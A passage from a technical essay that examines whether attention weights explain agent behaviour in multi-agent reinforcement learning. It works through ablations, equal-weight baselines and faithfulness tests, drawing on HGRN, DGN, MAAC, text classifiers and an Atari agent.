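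The attention weights would not have shown this. The softmax never produces a negative weight, and it makes the weights sum to one whether the messages help, do nothing or do harm. A plot for a predator mid-hunt could have looked much like the plot for agent 0, with one neighbour weighted most heavily, and a researcher could have explained that neighbour's importance in a similar way. The nearest thing to a warning would be a weight close to 1 on the predator itself, which would suggest that it takes in little from the others' messages, but not that it would do better without them.

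This possibility makes the Pursuit result rather hard to reconcile with the reading of agent 0. A predator that gave itself almost all the weight would act much like one without communication, so the full network could in principle have come close to the higher score, but training did not get it there. Even if attention picked out the most useful neighbour in Surviving, it apparently failed in Pursuit to screen out information that made the agents do worse. So it isn't safe to assume that training makes attention weights reflect usefulness.

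Ye and colleagues suggest that the messages distract the predators. To trap prey, a predator has to form a stable enclosure with nearby teammates it can already see, and information from far away only interferes. *Revisiting Communication Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from the Dimensional Analysis Perspective* (2025) offers some support for the general idea, noting that only some agents have useful information to share and that redundant messages can harm learning.

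But distraction does not easily explain CommNet's result. Its predators receive an average over the whole team, most of which is presumably far away, yet they scored 5222, slightly above DQN. A more direct test would be to remove only the second attention layer, so that predators receive information from their direct neighbours but not from their neighbours' neighbours. If distraction explains the Pursuit result, this should raise the reward. *Space-Air-Ground Integrated Mobile Crowdsensing for Partially Observable Data Collection* includes this ablation for data-collecting drones. Removing one layer lowered the combined score from 0.89 to 0.81, and removing both lowered it to 0.80, so most of the benefit on this measure depended on having the second layer.

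The harm could also have occurred during training. Attention layers add parameters and make each agent's input depend on what its neighbours are doing while all of them are still learning. This could hinder learning even if the finished policy hardly uses the messages. The rewards are compatible with both explanations, but the explanations lead to different readings of the attention weights. If messages distract the trained predators, a high weight on a neighbour may correctly indicate influence, though of an unhelpful kind. If the damage came from training, a neighbour with a high weight may have hardly any influence.

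Communication has helped agents in other games. *MUTE* (2026) reports that in a StarCraft scenario from a set designed for communication, agents performed significantly worse the less they could communicate during training. The Pursuit result therefore probably reflects what predators need to know in that game, or how this network learns it, rather than a general drawback of communication.

### Retraining produces a different policy

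*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) states that an ablation used to interpret a given model should change only the component in question and leave the rest of the model fixed. HGRN's ablations do not meet this standard because each version was trained separately.

In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) measure how much a fixed model relies on an input by scrambling that input and dividing the new error by the original error. A ratio of 1 means no reliance. Models that predict almost equally well can have very different ratios for the same input. In the drone game, Soft-HGRN trained without communication earned only 7% less reward, so some good policies don't need messages. The policy trained with communication might still do very badly if its messages were scrambled after training.

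The two kinds of check gave different results for the data-collecting drones. Training without the attention layers lowered the combined score by about 0.10. Cutting every link after training lowered it by 0.05 for the policy trained with unreliable links and by 0.19 for the other. As an estimate of the value of communication, the ablation figure is therefore too high for the first policy and too low for the second.

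Removing the attention layers may not measure the effect of communication alone. The policy trained with unreliable links scored 0.89, apparently in tests where half the links failed, so it should still reach about 0.84 with no links at all. The network trained without attention layers reached 0.80. If these figures are comparable, the attention layers helped drones even when no neighbour could reach them, perhaps by adding a further stage of processing or by making training easier.

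In object detection, the two procedures have even ranked components differently. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, studied DETR, a network that locates objects in images. When DETR's developers removed the encoder before training, accuracy fell by 3.9 percentage points, less than half the loss from taking predictions at the first decoder block instead of the last. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected the encoder's attention layers to be the least sensitive components they tested. But when they set half the parameters in those layers' input matrices to zero in the trained network, its score for placing boxes around objects fell by 39 points, the largest drop for any component. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the accuracy measures differ and a half-zeroed layer may send later layers signals unlike those they received in training.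 They still suggest that a trained network can depend heavily on a component even if it could have learned to work without it.

### Average reward and single moments

The 312-point loss in Surviving could come from moments quite unlike times 2 to 4 of agent 0's encounter. For example, foragers might mainly use messages to avoid food that others are about to reach. Removing communication would then lower the score even if agent 0 did not use agent 1's report at time 2.

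Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, accept that agents must be using a channel if adding it raises their reward, but call the increase a coarse measure. In simple matrix games, they found that some agents sent messages that carried information about their own next action but had no effect on the other agent. Looking only at the messages would have suggested that the agents were communicating. For a more direct measure, Lowe and colleagues substitute each possible message in turn and record how the receiver's action probabilities change. A similar test here would compare agent 0's Q-values at time 2 when it receives agent 1's actual message and when it receives a message from an agent that sees no food.

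A cruder version replaces messages throughout an episode. *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that trained agents performed significantly worse when random messages replaced the real ones. This tests the policy that learned to use the messages, but it still measures only overall performance, not the effect of messages at a particular step.

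### The parts that the ablations removed together

Old memory can pass through the GRU in two ways, through the candidate state, which the reset gate affects, or by direct copying, which it doesn't. Removing the GRU blocks both, so the loss of reward can't show which one carried most of the memory. A test of the reset gate would have to leave the rest of the GRU in place. For example, one could hold the gate in the trained policy at its time 2 value and check whether the Q-values at time 4 change.

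Removing communication doesn't isolate the effect of the attention weights either, because it removes the messages too. Foragers that weighted every neighbour's message equally might also have scored around 194 in Surviving. In that case, the benefit would have come simply from receiving messages, and the ranking of neighbours that Ye and colleagues interpreted would have made no difference to the reward.

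## Learned attention compared with equal weights in other multi-agent systems

Retraining the network with equal attention weights can test whether ranking neighbours increases the agents' reward. The agents still exchange messages, but each one takes a plain average of what it receives. Jiang and colleagues ran this comparison on DGN, which Ye and colleagues later used as a baseline.

### Equal weights in the policy

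In DGN, attention is part of the network that computes the Q-values, so it helps determine what the agents do. Each agent receives vectors from its three nearest neighbours. A variant called DGN-M replaces attention with a mean, so the agent's own vector and the three it receives each have a weight of one quarter.

In a game called battle, 20 agents fight 12 enemies that can move further and attack in more directions. An enemy dies after six hits, so the agents need to attack together. Agents with learned weights earned a mean reward of 0.84 and made 208 kills, compared with 0.50 and 121 kills for agents with equal weights. In jungle, the food dilemma, agents with equal weights attacked each other about twice as often as those with learned weights.

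The third task is routing, in which the agents are data packets that choose their next router and try to avoid congested links. With 20 packets in the network, the mean delay was 8.1 steps with learned weights and 9.8 with equal weights. It was 8.7 steps when every packet followed its shortest path and waited at full links.

Learned weighting clearly helped in these games, but Jiang and colleagues illustrate the agents' behaviour, such as surrounding an enemy, without plotting the attention weights. Their results therefore can't confirm or refute an interpretation of any particular weight.

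In *TarMAC* (2018), agents search a map for targets of a given colour, and attention again feeds the policy. In one example, agent 4 is looking for blue and starts attending to agent 2 when agent 2 passes something blue. *TarMAC* explains this by suggesting that agent 2's key probably encodes the colour it sees, while agent 4's query encodes the colour it is looking for. The paper also compares attention with an equal-weights version, which gives every agent the same average of all messages.

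| Task | No communication | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle, mean reward | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Routing, 20 packets, mean reward | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Routing, 40 packets, mean reward | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Colour search, small map, all seek red | 95.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Colour search, larger map, all seek red | 83.6% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| Colour search, larger map, different colours | 69.1% | 82.4% | 85.8% |

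For DGN, the no-communication scores come from DQN, which differs from DGN in more than the missing messages. With that caveat, equal weights achieved 61% of learned attention's gain over no communication in battle, and about 80% or more in every other row. In the colour search, learned weights made a visible difference only when the agents wanted different colours. That gain was 3.4 points, with reported spreads of 2.5 and 2.1 points, so it is not very reliable.

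An average can work this well because the senders can do some of the selecting. If every agent is looking for red, an agent that sees no red can send a vector close to zero, so the average mostly reflects the agents that see red. If the agents are looking for different colours, the message could have a separate slot for each colour, and agent 4 would use only the blue slot of the average. Such a message is harder to learn and takes up more space, which may be why learned weights begin to help when agents are looking for different colours.

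### What the equal-weights test can establish

Replacing attention with a mean and retraining is a component ablation, so it has the same limits as HGRN's ablations. It tests whether unequal weighting helps training produce a policy with higher reward, not whether the weight on agent 2 shows which neighbour drove agent 4's action at a particular step.

Equal weights did as well as learned weights when every agent wanted red, but the policy trained with attention might still do worse if someone made its weights equal after training. In battle, where learned weights did better, the neighbour with the highest weight may have had little effect on many individual choices, like neighbour B in the forager example.

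The gain in battle may not come entirely from unequal weights, either. DGN has eight attention heads, so an agent can form eight different weighted sums of the same four vectors. If all the weights are equal, every head starts from the same average. Replacing attention with the mean therefore also removes the network's ability to summarise its neighbours in several ways. Testing a version with a single learned head would help to separate the two effects.

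Plots of attention can also reflect what the designers asked for. Jiang and colleagues trained another version of DGN with an extra term in the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\alpha_t \,\|\, \alpha_{t+1}\big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the agent's distribution of attention in the upper layer at step $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much that distribution differs from the one at the next step. The penalty raised the reward in battle from 0.84 to 0.91, and the agents were less easily distracted by newcomers. But if an agent trained this way attends steadily to one neighbour, some of that steadiness is due to the penalty.

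*Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Relevance Graphs* (Malysheva, Sohn and colleagues, 2018) describes MAGNet, a system that plays Pommerman, a game in which agents lay bombs. MAGNet learns a graph whose edge weights represent how relevant each agent or object is to another. Training pushes some of these weights towards values set by hand. For example, if a bomb kills an agent, a rule assigns a high weight to the edge between them. A plot in which bombs look important is therefore weak evidence that the network discovered their importance. In an ablation, replacing the self-attention layer that generates the graph with an ordinary feed-forward network lowered the win rate from 71.3% to 67.1%. The ablation did not test equal edge weights.

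### Attention that the deployed agent never uses

Iqbal and Sha (2018), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put attention in the critic instead. Their system, MAAC, gives each agent a policy that receives only that agent's own observation. During training, a critic also receives the observations and actions of all the other agents, and estimates the value

$$Q_i(o,a) = f_i\Big(e_i,\ \sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j\Big)$$

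where $e_i$ encodes agent $i$'s own information, $v_j$ is the value vector of agent $j$, and $f_i$ is a small network. The sum leaves out agent $i$ itself, so in the equal-weights variant each of the other $N-1$ agents gets a weight of $1/(N-1)$.

The clearest evidence for learned attention comes from Rover-Tower, a game in which four rovers have to reach their destinations but can't see their surroundings. Four towers can see the rovers and the destinations, and the game randomly pairs each tower with a rover at the start of an episode. A tower can send its rover one of five signals, and both lose reward in proportion to the rover's distance from its destination.

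Iqbal and Sha plotted one rover's attention over the towers under several pairings and concluded that the model learns to attend correctly. Equal weights did poorly in this game, which is consistent with their conclusion. The random pairing changes from episode to episode, but the correct target of attention is known because the critic needs the paired tower's observation to estimate the rover's future reward.

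In the other two games, the weighting made little difference. In Cooperative Navigation, a standard task where agents spread out over landmarks, learned weights scored −1.74 and equal weights −1.76. In Cooperative Treasure Collection, where hunters bring treasure to banks, Iqbal and Sha describe equal weights as competitive. They suggest that the critic has little need to weight some agents more than others there, because the agents share rewards and each agent's own observation is fairly informative.

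That result also weakens one of their other explanations. They built Treasure Collection to test how well methods perform with more agents, and found that MAAC's lead over MADDPG, whose critic joins all the observations and actions into one long input, grew with the size of the team. They attribute this to selective attention. But if equal weights do about as well in the same game, the lead probably comes more from summing the agents' vectors than from choosing among them.

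Even where the attention is correct, it describes the critic rather than the policy. Deleting the critic after training, or moving all its attention to the wrong tower, would not change any action. The rover does rely on its tower, but the evidence for that is the game's design, which gives the rover no other source of directions. In Cooperative Navigation, high attention from agent A's critic to agent B would not show whether A's policy reacts to B.

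The critic's weights can of course have shaped the policy during training, but a large weight doesn't guarantee even that. MAAC adjusts the policy according to the advantage of each action, which is its estimated value minus the average over the actions the agent might have taken instead:

$$A_i(o,a) = Q_i(o,a) - \sum_{a'}\pi_i(a'\mid o_i)\,Q_i\big(o,(a',a_{\setminus i})\big)$$

The term $a_{\setminus i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, which stay the same. Suppose a rover is equally likely to go north or east, and the critic values these actions at −6 and −8. The average is −7, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Now the critic takes in the tower's observation, which shows that the rover is already close to its goal, and raises both values by 5, to −1 and −3. The average becomes −2, and the advantages are still +1 and −1. The observation has changed the critic's estimates considerably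 but not this update to the rover's policy, which would change only if the difference between the two values changed.

### Attention entropy and agents with corrupted observations

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a test with an even more explicit correct answer in *Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Three agents play a version of Cooperative Navigation in which only one "gifted" agent observes the true positions of the landmarks, while the others receive inaccurate positions. If attention picks out useful information, it should favour the gifted agent. The system, FT-Attn, uses nearly the same critic as MAAC, with four attention heads.

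To follow the weights over training, Geng and colleagues plot their entropy, as Iqbal and Sha also did. For one agent and one head, this is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j\neq i}\alpha_{ij}\ln\alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is 0 when one agent gets all the attention and reaches its maximum, $\ln(N-1)$ for $N$ agents, when all the others get equal shares. With two other agents the maximum is 0.69, which is where the curves start. In Rover-Tower, with seven others, it is 1.95, so entropy values can't be compared directly between the games. Entropy is only a descriptive measure here, although some later systems include it in the training loss.

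During training, the entropy of some heads falls more than that of others. Geng and colleagues report that the agents favour two of the four heads and that each agent uses its own combination. Iqbal and Sha found similar variety among the rovers in Rover-Tower, but the agents in Treasure Collection used the heads in much the same way. They attribute this difference to the rewards, which are individual in Rover-Tower and shared in Treasure Collection.

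Low entropy shows that a head concentrates on one agent, but not which one. Weights of 0.9 on the gifted agent and 0.1 on the other give an entropy of 0.33, and so do the reverse weights. A head that had learned to attend to the wrong agent would therefore produce the same entropy curve.

Heatmaps of the individual weights show where each agent directs its attention. Geng and colleagues present them for teams of five with one to four gifted agents, and conclude that the agents have learned to select the correct observations. This evidence is limited, but it is better than the reading of HGRN's agent 0 because the experimenters decided in advance which information was reliable.

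However, the heatmaps come from the easiest version of the game. The game has three versions: in Fixed, the same agent is gifted throughout training; in Alternating, the gifted agent may change between episodes; and in Dynamic, the gifted agent is whichever is nearest the centre of the map. The table gives the mean reward per episode in each version for teams of three.

| Method | Fixed | Alternating | Dynamic |
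|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, no shared observations | −54.00 | −58.67 | −63.44 |
| Meta-agent, all observations shared | −39.95 | −51.42 | −60.98 |
| FT-Attn | −40.89 | −42.75 | −42.48 |
| DDPG-OC, optimal sharing | −39.26 | −43.44 | −41.25 |

In Fixed, the meta-agent, which has no attention and receives every observation, did slightly better than FT-Attn. A network can evidently learn over many episodes to rely on agent 1 without being able to tell good observations from bad ones, and the heatmaps from Fixed may show only this learned reliance. Dynamic is a harder test because the network has to recognise the gifted agent as the agents move. FT-Attn beat the meta-agent by 18.5 points there, which suggests that selection is useful in that setting. However, the paper shows entropy curves but no heatmaps for Dynamic. A plot of the weight on the gifted agent at each step would show whether attention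 followed it.

The heatmaps also show only the heads that each agent appeared to use most. This makes them easier to read, but the remaining heads feed into the critic too and may attend to corrupted observations.

When only agent 1 is gifted, its row of the heatmap has no correct pattern, because FT-Attn excludes an agent's attention to itself and agent 1 has to distribute all its attention among four agents with bad information. Some attention to a corrupted agent is also not necessarily a mistake, because the critic receives that agent's action too, which is accurate.

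When there are several gifted agents, the weights on them are unequal. Geng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the agents select the most relevant of the correct observations. This interpretation goes beyond the known answer. All the gifted agents see the true landmarks, so much of their information is the same, and the network could divide its attention between them more or less arbitrarily.

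It is also unclear what the weights can explain about the agents' behaviour. In the equations, attention is part of the critic, and each policy receives only its own observation. The later journal version, *Attention-Based Fault-Tolerant Approach for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, also describes attention as selecting information for the critics. In that case, an agent with false landmark positions could not learn the true ones while acting, however good its critic was. Geng and colleagues give this reason for MADDPG's poor scores, yet FT-Attn scores close to a method that shares the correct observations during play. Perhaps its policies also receive some of the shared information in a way that the equations omit. If so, the heatmaps might show what information the agents use when acting, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

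### Heatmaps of action-graph policies

Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, interpret attention that agents use when they act. They build a graph with one node for every combination of an agent and an action available to it. Each node starts from an encoding of the agent's observation and the action. Two layers of attention then pass information between the nodes, and each agent averages its own nodes into a "coordination context", which it uses to compute its Q-values. The agents choose simultaneously, without seeing each other's choices.

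In one test game, six agents each receive a random number between 0 and 1. The team scores +1 if exactly the two agents with the highest numbers act, and −1 otherwise. An agent that knows only its own number can do little better than act when that number exceeds two thirds. If all six agents follow this rule, the team succeeds in 33% of rounds. Action-graph policies succeeded in 95.7% of rounds, and the other methods in 23 to 45%.

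Gupta and colleagues plot the weights between all twelve nodes after training. Some heads link an agent's two actions, and others link the "act" nodes of different agents. When the weights are averaged over the heads, each "act" node attends broadly to the other agents' "act" nodes. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as an implicit count of how many agents will act.

Three ablations accompany the heatmaps. Removing either the links between different agents or the whole graph lowered performance to the level of the independent methods. Training with policy gradients instead of Q-learning made little difference. The agents evidently need information from each other, as the rules of the game imply, because an agent that sees only one number can't tell whether that number is among the top two. But none of the ablations kept the links and made the weights equal.

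Equal weights might be enough for this game. Suppose the encoder marks each agent with a 1 if its number is above 0.7 and a 0 if not. An average of 2/6 then means that two agents are above 0.7, and those two can act. With marks for many thresholds, each agent could work out its rank quite precisely from the averages. If training found a solution like this, agents would still fail when the links were removed, even though they didn't need the pattern of weights shown in the heatmaps.

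The idea of a count also needs care, because the nodes represent available actions rather than chosen ones. Agent 3's "act" and "don't act" nodes both encode the same random number, along with a label for the action. Another agent can learn agent 3's number from either node, and might infer from it what agent 3 will do. Moving attention from one of these nodes to the other therefore need not change the information that agent receives.

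A second version of the game subtracts a penalty of 0.5 when two agents both act and their numbers are less than 0.1 apart. In this version, several heads direct attention from "act" nodes to other agents' "don't act" nodes. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as the agents resolving near-ties and avoiding the penalty.

The scoring rules don't fit the second half of that interpretation very well. If the top two agents are less than 0.1 apart and both act, the team still scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, whereas any other choice scores −1 or less. The penalty therefore reduces the reward for the best choice without changing which choice is best. With six random numbers, the top two are this close in 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of rounds. Agents that avoided the penalty in those rounds could succeed at most 53% of the time, but the paper reports about 96%, so the trained agents must usually accept it. They do have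 to avoid acting in other close pairs, but the original game already required that.

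## Tests of attention as explanation in text classifiers, Atari agents and graph networks

None of the comparisons with equal weights changed a trained policy's attention weights. Researchers have repeatedly made such changes to trained text classifiers, mostly in a dispute that began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a classifier's predictions. These classifiers have much the same parts as HGRN, but the recurrent network comes before attention. It reads the text and produces one vector per word, attention takes a weighted sum of these vectors, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction.

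### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights have two properties they would expect if the weights explained a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. The texts included film reviews, news articles and hospital notes. Most of the classifiers used a bidirectional LSTM, a gated recurrent network that reads the text in both directions.

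For the first property, they compared attention with two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction after deleting the word. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention had a mean correlation of 0.37 with the gradients and about 0.30 with the leave-one-out scores. In telling hockey posts from baseball posts, all the correlations were below 0.15.

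Neither measure is a ground truth, as Jain and Wallace acknowledge, and many irrelevant words add noise to any ranking. But noise should also have weakened the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was higher by 0.2 or more on average. The results also depended heavily on the encoder. With a simple encoder that processes each word separately, attention's correlation with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. An LSTM's vector for the word "waste" also contains information about the surrounding words, so the weight on that vector doesn't measure attention to "waste" alone.

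HGRN's first attention layer is closer to the simple encoder in this respect, because each vector it receives encodes one agent's current observation. Its second layer receives vectors that are already mixtures, as the LSTM's are.

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of trained classifiers. In one negative film review, "waste" had a high weight and the predicted probability of a positive review was 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed the output by a median of only 0.006. An optimiser then found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction. For most tasks, the search maximised the difference from the original weights while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and this difference was often close to the largest possible.

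The main exception was a set of hospital notes that the classifier had labelled as showing diabetes. These notes tend to contain a few telltale words, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

The general result is partly due to arithmetic. The average IMDb review in this dataset has 179 words, and a two-class classifier reduces each word's vector to a single number, so many different sets of weights give the same weighted average. An agent with three neighbours has only four weights, including its own, and because they must sum to 1, only three can vary freely. If the rest of the network were linear and the agent chose among four directions, fixing the differences between its Q-values would usually fix the weights too. The result should therefore be weaker for small neighbourhoods, unless several neighbours send nearly the same message or only the chosen action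 has to stay the same.

### Erasing what attention favours

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the more modest question of whether a high weight on an input to the attention layer means that the input matters to the output. In a trained classifier, they set the weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1, which Di Mauro and colleagues call deletion.

Their main classifiers predicted a text's topic or star rating using bidirectional GRUs followed by attention over sentences. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than erasing a random sentence did. In the exceptions, the two sentences usually had similar weights. This is evidence that the weights contain information about how important each sentence is to the prediction.

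However, even when the top sentence had 0.4 more weight than the random one, erasing either one often had nearly the same effect. In 84 to 90% of test documents, neither erasure changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith attribute this partly to redundancy, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

They then erased items in the order given by different rankings until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should require few erasures. Ranking by attention usually took fewer erasures than a random order, but often more than ranking by gradient, which measures how much the support for the predicted class would change with each attention weight. For every classifier with an encoder, documents where the gradient ranking took fewer erasures outnumbered those where attention took fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. The forager with neighbours B, C and D shows how this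 can happen. Attention ranks B first, so changing the action takes two deletions, while the gradient ranks C first, and deleting C alone changes the action.

As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention did much better without an encoder. The class then changed after far fewer erasures, and ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by gradient, or better. The GRUs had apparently spread the relevant information over many vectors, so no small set of them was necessary.

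Of the text experiments, this test seems the most useful for agents because they regularly lose neighbours during training. Its results suggest that the neighbour with the highest weight will often matter more than a random one, but they give much less reason to think that this neighbour determined the action.

### Whether the substitute weights count

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made two objections to the search for alternative weights. The first is that the rest of the classifier has learned to work with the trained component that computes the weights. Jain and Wallace disconnected that component and chose new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any single trained model would produce those weights.

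The second objection is that attention provides one possible explanation, so the existence of another does not make it false. This helps if an explanation only has to be plausible, because several plausible accounts of a prediction can coexist. But the reading of agent 0 is a claim about what happened inside the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that being able to get the same prediction from very different weights is a problem for strict claims of this kind.

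They first checked which tasks needed attention at all by training classifiers with equal attention weights. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes notes, from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews, and by less than 0.01 on two news tasks. They excluded the news tasks, arguing that attention "is not explanation if you don't need it". This is a sensible way to choose test cases, but as with DGN, retraining with equal weights doesn't show whether the original classifiers used their unequal weights.

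To answer their own first objection, they trained an adversary, a complete second classifier $a$ that imitates the predictions of the original classifier $b$ while using different attention. For each text, the training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b) - \lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

The first term is the total variation distance, which for two classes is the difference in predicted probability. The second term rewards different attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that term counts. The same component now had to produce the weights for every text.

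The outcome depended on the task. On IMDb, one adversary kept an F1 score of 0.905 although its attention differed from the original by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 (the maximum is 0.69). Its predicted probabilities changed by only 0.022 on average. On diabetes notes, an adversary with a similar difference in attention dropped to an F1 of 0.690, though a more moderate difference of 0.409 did not lower the score. Jain and Wallace's search had exaggerated how easily the weights could change, but on some tasks a consistently trained classifier could still combine very different weights with nearly the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this too, and add that it should worry anyone who wants one true interpretation from attention.

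Their remaining experiment tested whether the weights were useful outside the network that produced them. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately, and imposed attention weights from different sources on it. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores. SST is a set of sentences from film reviews.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
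| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful in three tasks and nearly tied in the fourth, so training had not distributed them arbitrarily. The adversary's weights were of little use except on anaemia notes.

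But weights can be useful to another classifier without being faithful to the model they came from. A weight may correctly mark "waste" as a negative word even if the LSTM classifier would have made the same prediction without it. The adversary's bad scores also don't show that its weights are unfaithful to the adversary. Its LSTM could have moved information about "waste" into the vector for "was". A high weight on "was" would then be faithful to that network but useless to a classifier that sees each word alone.

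*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) raises a related difficulty. Without knowing the valid explanations for a text, nobody can tell whether very different weights are deceptive or another valid explanation. The effect also seems to depend on the type of task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the adversarial training did not produce different attention in question answering or in judging whether one sentence follows from another. These tasks have more possible outputs than two-class sentiment, which may allow fewer alternative weights.

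Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, masked the words with the highest attention instead of substituting other weights. They then retrained the classifier, recomputed attention on the masked texts, and repeated the process. If the words with high attention are important, accuracy should fall faster than it does with random masking. Recomputing attention each time deals with redundancy, because once a word is masked, another word with the same information should move up the ranking.

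On eight of the datasets from the original dispute, they found that faithfulness depended on the model and the task, and that none of the measures they compared was consistently best. Since the classifier changes at every round, this tests whether attention finds informative words in a dataset more than whether it explains any individual prediction.

### Removing low weights from an Atari agent

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) brought this kind of test to reinforcement learning in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. Their agent plays Atari games and attends to positions on the screen instead of other agents. A vision network divides each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions and computes a key and a value for each. Four attention heads then take weighted sums of the values over all 540 positions. The queries come from the agent's recurrent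 memory, so the memory's contents can directly change where the agent attends, which is impossible in HGRN.

All visual information has to pass through these sums to reach the part that chooses actions. This avoids one problem with HGRN, whose skip connections carry information around the attention layers. But the vision network has already combined information from nearby positions and earlier frames before the sums are computed.

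To check that the agent really used the regions with high weights, Mott and colleagues removed the low ones in the trained agent. Any weight below a fraction $t$ of the head's largest weight became zero, and the others were rescaled:

$$\alpha'_j = \frac{\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}[\alpha_j \ge t\,\alpha_{\max}]}{\sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathbf{1}[\alpha_k \ge t\,\alpha_{\max}]}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They ran the agent in four games and report that its performance did not degrade for $t$ up to 0.1. At $t = 0.1$, the mean score over 15 runs, as a percentage of the unmodified agent's score, was 88 ± 11 in Breakout, 89 ± 13 in Ms. Pacman, 98 ± 12 in Space Invaders and 116 ± 29 in Seaquest. These scores show no clear loss, but those for Breakout and Ms. Pacman are also compatible with a drop of about a fifth.

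The agent could evidently play about as well without the small attention weights. Someone looking at its attention map can therefore ignore the dark areas with some confidence, at least when explaining its overall performance in these games.

The test can't rank the bright areas against each other, because it leaves all of them in place. A region with a weight of 0.3 might matter more than one with 0.6, and the scores would be the same. For the forager whose neighbours have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the threshold would be 0.06, so the test would remove none of them. In small neighbourhoods, the test may often leave the policy unchanged.

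A second experiment comes closer to a ranking. Mott and colleagues blurred one small part of the image at a time and measured the change in the action probabilities and in the agent's estimate of future reward. In Ms. Pacman, blurring mainly affected the action probabilities when it was near the player, and these places matched one attention head. The places that affected the reward estimate matched another head, which attended further ahead along the paths. Heads in the same network can thus serve different purposes, and a high weight in the second head would be a poor explanation of the next move. They compared the maps by looking at example frames and did not measure how well the maps agreed.

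They also pasted an extra fish into the video feed of Seaquest, at a place and time where none had appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. The fish existed only in the image, so it didn't disappear, and the agent turned back and fired again. The fish could affect the agent's actions only through the attention sums, so it was a known cause of both the attention and the behaviour. A comparable test for agent 0 would add food to agent 1's observation and record the attention weights and Q-values.

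### One ranking for every receiver

The Atari agent's queries change with its memory. When Mott and colleagues replaced these queries with learned constants, the agent did worse in five of the seven games they tried, about the same in Enduro, and far better in Seaquest. The original graph-attention formula has a similar restriction, which Brody and colleagues call static attention, because the ranking within each head is fixed.

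It comes from the separate parts of the score for receiver and sender, which use the two halves $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the learned vector $a$:

$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(a_1^\top W e_i + a_2^\top W e_j\big)$$

LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones, typically to a fifth of their size. Suppose only neighbours B and C are in range, and the sender's part is 2 for B and 1 for C. If the receiver's part is 0, the scores are 2 and 1, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the receiver's part is −4, the sums are −2 and −3, which LeakyReLU shrinks to scores of −0.4 and −0.6, and the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The weights are more even in the second case, but no receiver can give C more weight than B.

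In GATv2, Brody and colleagues apply the LeakyReLU before multiplying by $a$:

$$s_{ij} = a^\top\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W\,[e_i\,\|\,e_j]\big)$$

The function now acts on several separate combinations of receiver and sender, so the ranking of senders can reverse from one receiver to another. For example, suppose the receiver has a single feature $q$, the sender has a single feature $k$, and the learned matrices produce the score $\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(q+k) + \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(-q-k)$, which equals $0.8\,|q+k|$. If sender B has $k = 1$ and sender C has $k = -1$, their scores are 1.6 and 0 for a receiver with $q = 1$, but 0 and 1.6 for a receiver with $q = -1$.

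The practical difference shows up in an artificial task where some nodes have a letter and a number, others have only a letter, and each node without a number has to find the one that goes with its letter. The original formula with one head failed to fit even the training data. With eight heads it fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 solved the task perfectly with one head, even with 100 letters. The colour search in *TarMAC* has the same structure, since an agent looking for blue and one looking for red need to attend to different teammates.

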